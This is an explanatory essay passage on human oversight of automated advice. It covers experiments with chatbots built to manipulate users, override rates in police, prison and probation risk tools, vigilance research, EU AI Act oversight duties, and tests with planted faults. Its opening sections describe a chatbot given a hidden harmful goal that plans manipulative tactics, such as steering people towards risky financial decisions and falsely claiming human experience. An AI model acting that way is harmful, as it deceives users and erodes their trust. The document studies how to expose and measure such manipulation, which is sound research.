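An experimenter can test disclosure without a detector's mistakes by taking the labels from the manipulative chatbot itself. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) did this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, where 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they were unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing someone towards risky financial decisions. Before each reply, it planned whether to use a manipulative tactic and which hidden motive the tactic would serve. An interface called DISARM showed this plan to 238 participants, while the other 250 used an ordinary chat window.

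After the chatbot's third reply, people using DISARM saw a notice that it could be manipulative. Small tags then marked the manipulative replies. Clicking on a reply highlighted the relevant words and explained the tactic and the motive behind it. A summary counted the tactics and motives used so far.

Before and after the conversation, people rated how true they thought the belief promoted by the chatbot was, from 0 to 100. Without DISARM, this rating rose by 15.3 points on average. With DISARM, it rose by 3.3 points, which is 78% less. The difference was 12.1 points after allowing for the topic, with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 16.3. This is strong evidence that the interface protected people from this chatbot, at least in the beliefs they reported immediately afterwards. (Some may have reported a smaller change because the interface had made clear what the researchers were studying.)

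However, everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether DISARM helps people distinguish honest from manipulative advisers. Good advice should also change people's beliefs. If the interface reduced the effect of sound advice by 12 points too, it would have made people harder to influence without making them more discerning.

The closest available measure of unwarranted distrust is people's opinion of AI assistants in general. That opinion had fallen in both groups by the end of the study, after the researchers revealed the chatbot's hidden goal. The belief that AI assistants have users' best interests in mind fell further among people with DISARM (by 0.32 standard deviations). This distrust may be warranted, since people had just learned what a chatbot could do, but it could carry over to honest assistants.

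A version of DISARM for other companies' chatbots couldn't read the chatbots' plans and would have to detect manipulation from the text. Smith and colleagues tried this with a language model, which hardly agreed with human annotators. It scored between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two annotators agreed only moderately with each other, at 0.35 to 0.49, even though they were looking for manipulation. Two human coders reached 0.78 for the more obvious dark patterns in the watchdog experiment.

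The effect of inaccurate labels on DISARM's users is therefore unknown. It is also unclear which part of the interface helped. The initial notice alone may have made people sceptical, or people may have used the explanations of motives to decide which claims to discount. An experimenter could test both questions by giving some people the notice alone and others the notice with randomly placed tags. Each version would need testing with both an honest and a manipulative chatbot. If random tags protected people as well as accurate ones, the benefit would come from general suspicion.

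### Noticing and resisting

Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be distinct outcomes, because dismissible alerts reduced how often people followed the chatbot but did not increase flags. People with these alerts also rated the presence of dark patterns no higher than people without help did (3.1 versus 3.5 on a seven-point scale).

Flags may be a poor measure of whether people with alerts noticed dark patterns, though. Once the dog had barked and named a dark pattern, they had little reason to flag the same message themselves. People who had to write a reply to the alert had even less reason, because they had already responded to it, and they flagged the fewest messages.

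An alert could still plausibly protect people who don't conclude that the chatbot is manipulating them. For example, an alert about the hotels might lead someone to look up the ratings and prices and choose the better hotel. That person has resisted the steering, but may think the chatbot just described the hotels poorly.

The watchdog experiment offers less evidence for the opposite case, in which people notice manipulation and follow the advice anyway. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that people flagged false claims of human experience most often, at 14%, yet followed 73% of the accompanying suggestions. Both figures could be true even if people rejected the suggestion every time they flagged such a message. People who did better on a test of recognising misinformation also flagged more messages but did not follow significantly fewer suggestions. Since most people flagged nothing,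 these correlations provide little evidence about what people do after noticing manipulation. A more direct test would compare how often people followed the suggestions they had flagged with how often they followed the rest.

A person can also notice manipulation and still sensibly follow the suggestion. If a chatbot recommends a bakery and falsely claims to remember the smell of its bread, that doesn't make the bakery a bad choice. A person may need more reason to reject a useful suggestion than to doubt the adviser.

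DISARM changed people's opinions of the chatbot and their beliefs after talking to it. On a seven-point scale, people rated the chatbot's advice as more biased with the interface than without it (an average of 5.6 versus 4.3) and trusted its good intentions less (3.5 versus 5.0). Their willingness to act on the advice fell by 0.52 standard deviations, less than the 0.84 drop in trust in its intentions. This suggests that some people distrusted the chatbot but still found its advice usable.

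People rarely accused the chatbot of manipulating them, even with its tactics labelled. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that people with DISARM sent. In 40.5%, people continued the conversation without resistance. They disputed the content of the advice in 28.4%, but challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the belief the chatbot promoted (a correlation of 0.28). Challenging its motives had no clear relationship with the direction in which people's beliefs changed. These correlations don't show that arguing back protects people, because those who already disagreed with the chatbot had more reason to argue.

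## What oversight at work shows, and how overseers could be tested

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew which advice was faulty because they had arranged the faults themselves. Organisations that use automated advice rarely have this knowledge. They usually have an override rate, the share of outputs that staff changed or rejected. If b is the share of outputs that are faulty,

override rate = b × H + (1 − b) × F

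The rate is one number that depends on three unknown ones, so very different overseers can produce the same rate.

### Five per cent in Spain

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to score the risk that a woman will suffer further domestic violence. Officers can raise the score if they think the danger is greater. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. The same figure appears in Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, and in the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If all three rest on the 2014 study, the figure is weak evidence of police practice today.

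Suppose 100 of every 1,000 scores are too low, and compare two officers who each raise 50 scores.

| | Scores that were too low, raised (H) | Other scores, raised (F) | Override rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 41% | 1% | 5% | 2.10 | 1.28 |
| Officer B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 1.64 |

Officer A finds 41 of the 100 women whose danger VioGén has underestimated, and Officer B finds 5, the number expected from picking files at random. The base rate matters too. If only 20 scores in 1,000 were too low, an officer who raised 18 of them and 32 of the others would also override 5% of scores, but with a d' of about 3.1.

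Because officers keep 95% of the scores, Eticas concludes that an algorithm is in effect making the decision. That describes Officer B well, but Officer A also keeps 95% of them.

Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that human oversight of VioGén fails in practice, and suggests why staff might agree with a program too often. An official who departs from the score has to justify it in writing and takes the blame if things go wrong, while one who follows the score can blame the program. These incentives would raise the threshold for overriding even in officials who are good at recognising bad scores. But the argument rests on documents and earlier research, and its figure of 70% to 90% for how often workers accept a program's advice comes from a technology vendor.

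Sometimes the override rate reflects a manager's decision. In Poland, a program sorted job seekers into categories that determined how much help they received, and advisers had the authority to change the category. EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Their offices would have had low override rates no matter how well the advisers could spot mistakes.

### Why outcomes don't settle the matter

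Outcomes can be compared with the advice, though they may not show whether it was correct. In 2022, VioGén rated the risk to Lobna Hemid in Madrid as low, and the police accepted the rating. Seven weeks later, the man they had detained killed her. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a press report that about 8% of the women VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, reported further harm.

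These percentages are not miss rates, because a low rating is a forecast and may have been meant to convey roughly a 14% chance of harm. False alarms are even harder to count, because a high score leads to protection. If the police guard a woman's house and nothing happens, they can't tell whether the score was too high or the guard prevented an attack.

The same problem affects RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that professionals seem to agree with the program in the great majority of cases, but gives no exact rate. Eticas found only one official study with detailed outcomes, covering 410 prisoners on temporary release. Of those whom RisCanvi had rated at medium or high risk of violence, 42.7% did not reoffend. This figure describes the program's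 errors, but to assess the staff we'd also need to know which ratings they had questioned. Nobody can observe whether the prisoners who stayed inside would have reoffended if released.

### Overrides in American probation

The United States federal probation service has much better records. Its officers score each person's risk of reoffending on 15 factors, and the total places the person in one of four supervision levels. Officers can override the level with a supervisor's approval. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers had overridden the level for 10.6% of them, nearly always to a higher one. About half of these overrides followed a policy, mostly the one for people convicted of sex offences. The rest (5.1% of everyone assessed) were at the officer's discretion.

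The researchers compared how well the original and adjusted levels predicted rearrest, using the area under the ROC curve.

| Type of override | People | Area, original level | Area, adjusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The first row is weak evidence about anyone's discernment, because officers moved 93% of these people to the highest level, and a scale that puts nearly everyone at the same level can't predict much. The officers may also have been trying to prevent serious sexual offences, and rearrest for any offence is a poor measure of that risk.

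The discretionary overrides are more informative, and they made the predictions slightly worse. One likely reason is double counting, since officers most often justified these overrides by citing substance abuse, which the original score already covers.

Cohen and colleagues summarise an earlier study of people whose risk levels had been changed by officers. It found that these people reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original level. If the officers had picked out people whose scores were too low, those people should have been rearrested more often, so the officers' sensitivity to wrong scores seems to have been close to zero.

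But closer supervision may have prevented some offences, which would make a justified override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. This doesn't answer the objection, because they counted the same 27,480 people under both sets of levels, so the two totals had to match. To test which explanation is right, the service could record every request for an override and grant a random share of the doubtful ones. If the officers were right, the people left at their original level would be rearrested more often than others at that level.

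In the studies from elsewhere that Cohen and colleagues review, override rates range from 6.5% in a Canadian sample of adults to 74% among young Canadians who had committed sex offences. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the staff, because the tools, the rules and the people assessed all differed.

### Long watches and rare faults

An overseer may do the same work for hours and encounter very few faults. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this task since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for rare irregular movements. His participants noticed fewer of these movements as time went on, an effect now called the vigilance decrement.

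Many researchers have attributed the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection over time on a task, to falling sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that studies often measured only the hit rate, which also falls when people require stronger evidence before reporting a signal. They cite experiments in which attention and strategy changed separately and others in which both changed together, so no single component explains every decline. Stanislaw and Todorov reported that among industrial inspectors, the threshold usually changes rather than sensitivity.

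Suppose an overseer catches 80% of faults at the start of a shift and 60% at the end.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| End, if only the threshold (c) rose | 60% | 0.4% | 2.90 | 1.19 |
| End, if only sensitivity (d') fell | 60% | 7% | 1.72 | 0.61 |

False alarms can in principle distinguish the two explanations, but there are often too few of them. In 100 sound cases, a drop in the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.4% means going from two false alarms to fewer than one on average, and an overseer whose rate stayed at 2% would still raise none about 13% of the time. If the rate starts near zero, a stricter threshold can't lower it noticeably. Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend tasks that produce more false alarms from the start, for example by changing the instructions or rewards.

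Someone who trained on material full of faults and then finds hardly any at work should require stronger evidence before reporting one, so a stricter threshold is not necessarily a failure.

It's uncertain how much of this applies to reading advice. In the task that Skinner and Giesbrecht favour, images appear for 0.8 seconds each, and people respond to the one in ten that lasts 1.12 seconds. Detection declines within three minutes. A person whose attention wanders for a second can't go back to the image they missed, whereas a clerk can reread a loan recommendation or look up the applicant's income. Lapses of attention should therefore harm the clerk's work less, though a bored clerk may stop looking things up, which would also lower sensitivity. Changes in the threshold seem more likely to apply to advice, because they depend on how common the overseer thinks faults are rather than on how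 quickly the evidence disappears. Skinner and Giesbrecht present no new data, and their argument concerns only perceptual tasks. An experiment on advice would need to track hit and false-alarm rates, and the time spent on each case, over several hours of reading.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the companies that develop high-risk AI systems (providers) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems (deployers) to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

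None of these duties applies yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products.

Laux and Ruschemeier see a mismatch in the Act, which gives only providers an explicit duty concerning automation bias, although deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and training. They also fear that providers will try to meet the duty just by telling users that the bias exists. The trials of general warnings suggest that such a notice may well leave sensitivity unchanged.

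They also raise the possibility that providers will design systems to make overseers reject too much. A provider could do this by displaying doubts about every output, which lowers the overseer's threshold for rejecting it. Overseers would then agree with the system less often, and the provider could present this as a reduction in automation bias. This would harm the deployer and the people whose sound decisions the overseers had rejected.

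EDPS lists assumptions about oversight that it considers wrong or misleading, and several correspond to parts of the signal detection model. One is that explanations help people recognise a system's failures, which concerns sensitivity. Another is that overseers feel free to disagree, which concerns the threshold for acting. A third is that overseers have working tools for overriding the system. Without such tools, neither sensitivity nor threshold can affect the outcome. EDPS also rejects the assumption that oversight can make up for a defective system.

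In one study cited as evidence of over-reliance, 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggestions, and their accuracy fell when the suggestions were wrong. Their accuracy would also have fallen if they had given the suggestions the weight they deserved. To show over-reliance, we also need to know how much the correct suggestions helped and how often the AI was right.

The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They did not tend to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones. If people accept both kinds equally often, d' for acting on unfairness is zero. However, the professionals may have noticed the unfairness and accepted it, because they also tended to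 put their company's interests before fairness.

### Checklists and tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways an inspector could establish that oversight is effective. The first is a checklist, which would confirm that the system has a stop button and that overseers have received training and been told about their tendency to trust AI too much. A checklist is cheap, but overseers could satisfy every item and still miss most faults. The second is to have overseers monitor a system for a set time and record whether they detect its errors and override them. Such tests require expertise, may not carry over from one workplace to another, and might need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. The three authors suggest combining the approaches, using a test where the checklist leaves doubt.

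An overseer who rejected everything would pass a test that counted only detected errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes error detection from synergy, a more demanding goal in which people intervene on bad outputs and trust good ones, so that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Testing for synergy also requires measuring the false-alarm rate. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a seminar report, proposes another useful test, which compares the system's performance with and without oversight. This would include the harm done by false alarms, but wouldn't show whether a poor result came from low sensitivity or a badly placed threshold.

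### A test with planted faults

Airports already test baggage screeners with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and then tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping overseers attentive, but it can also measure how well they perform.

A bank could adapt the idea for clerks who check a program's loan recommendations. It would start with 40 past applications on which experienced staff agree about the right recommendation. For half the clerks, it would change 20 of the recommendations to wrong ones. For the other half, it would change the other 20, so that no application always came with a wrong recommendation. The bank would mix the 40 cases into the clerks' ordinary work and make sure that no answer to them affected a customer. Clerks would accept or reject each recommendation and say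 how sure they were, so that the bank could also check the assumption of equal spread.

Suppose a clerk rejects 16 of the 20 faulty recommendations and 4 of the 20 sound ones. With 80% hits and 20% false alarms, d' is 1.68. The usual approximation for its standard error is

SE² = H(1 − H) / (n₁ × h₁²) + F(1 − F) / (n₂ × h₂²)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of faulty and sound cases, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the standard bell curve at z(H) and z(F). Each numerator is the random variation in a single answer, which shrinks as the number of cases grows. The heights are there because the function z magnifies small differences between proportions near 0% or 100%, where the curve is low. Here each height is 0.28, each term is 0.16 / (20 × 0.078), or about 0.10, and the standard error is √0.204, or 0.45. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.89.

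| Faulty cases | Sound cases | 95% interval for d' | Same interval as accuracy, with no response bias | Margin for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.80 to 2.57 | 66% to 90% | ±0.44 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.05 to 2.32 | 70% to 88% | ±0.32 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.29 to 2.08 | 74% to 85% | ±0.20 |

All three rows assume the same rates, 80% and 20%. With 40 cases, the bank can't tell a mediocre clerk from an excellent one. Adding 980 sound cases helps less than adding 80 of each kind, because the shortage of faulty cases limits the precision. That is the main reason for planting faults at all. If one recommendation in a hundred were faulty, a clerk would have to check about 10,000 to meet 100 faults. (The approximation is itself rough with 20 cases, and breaks down when a clerk catches everything or raises no false alarms.)

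This imprecision matters if the bank uses the test to certify people. With a pass mark of 1.5, a clerk whose true d' is 1.68 would fail about a third of the time on 40 cases, and a clerk whose true d' is 1.0 would pass about one time in nine. With 100 cases of each kind, the better clerk would fail 18% of the time and the weaker one would almost never pass. It is harder to tell whether training has improved one clerk, because both scores are uncertain. Even with 100 cases of each kind before and after training, the margin for the difference is ±0.56. The bank can judge a whole department far more easily, since the margin for the average of 30 clerks with these rates is about ±0.16 if each checks 40 cases.

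### What planting does to the threshold

Half of the 40 test cases are faulty, which may be a far higher share than at work. If clerks realise this, they should lower their threshold during the test. Suppose a clerk with a d' of 1.68 has a threshold, c, of 0 in the test and 1 at work. The clerk catches 80% of the faults in the test and 44% at work, while false alarms fall from 20% to 3%. The bank would measure sensitivity correctly but badly overestimate how many faults the clerk catches at work. The test could also overstate sensitivity if clerks look harder when they expect more faults.

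False alarms may also be less burdensome in a test. An American probation officer who uses discretion to override a risk level must write a full justification and persuade a supervisor. A test in which officers only had to click "reject" would remove this burden and probably lower their threshold for rejecting advice.

The bank could measure the working threshold more accurately by spreading the planted faults over months. A clerk who checks 50 recommendations a day and meets one planted fault every two days would see 100 in about a year. But if 1% of the real recommendations are faulty, this still doubles the number of faults. A clerk with a d' of 1.68 should then lower c by about 0.4, according to the formula for the best threshold. If only one real recommendation in a thousand is faulty, the same planting makes faults 11 times as common relative to sound cases, and the best c falls by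 about 1.4.

Where a missed fault does great harm, the bank may want this effect. Planted faults would keep the threshold from drifting upwards, and the feedback would give clerks information they seldom get about real faults. But the results would describe clerks who work with planted faults, so the bank couldn't assume that they would go on catching as many if it stopped planting them.

Live testing also makes it less certain that the sound cases are sound, because some ordinary recommendations will contain real faults that nobody has found. If 5% of the supposedly sound cases are faulty, a clerk with a true hit rate of 80% and a true false-alarm rate of 20% will appear to have 23% false alarms and a d' of 1.58. The error is larger for clerks who raise few false alarms. A clerk with 80% hits and 1% false alarms would appear to have 5% false alarms and a d' of 2.5 instead of 3.2. Having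 experts recheck a sample of the supposedly sound cases that clerks rejected would reduce the error.

The planted faults must also resemble those the bank worries about. If staff invent crude errors, clerks may just learn to recognise those errors. Past mistakes by the same program would work better. To test for steered advice, the bank would need recommendations that are accurate but leave out a cheaper loan.

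To test whether clerks notice a slight skew, the bank would have to run a skewed version of the program on fictional applications in some weeks and the ordinary version in others, and ask the clerks after each week whether the program had favoured anyone. Each clerk would give only one judgement a week, so 20 skewed and 20 ordinary weeks would take most of a year. The margin would still be about ±0.89 for a clerk with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before.
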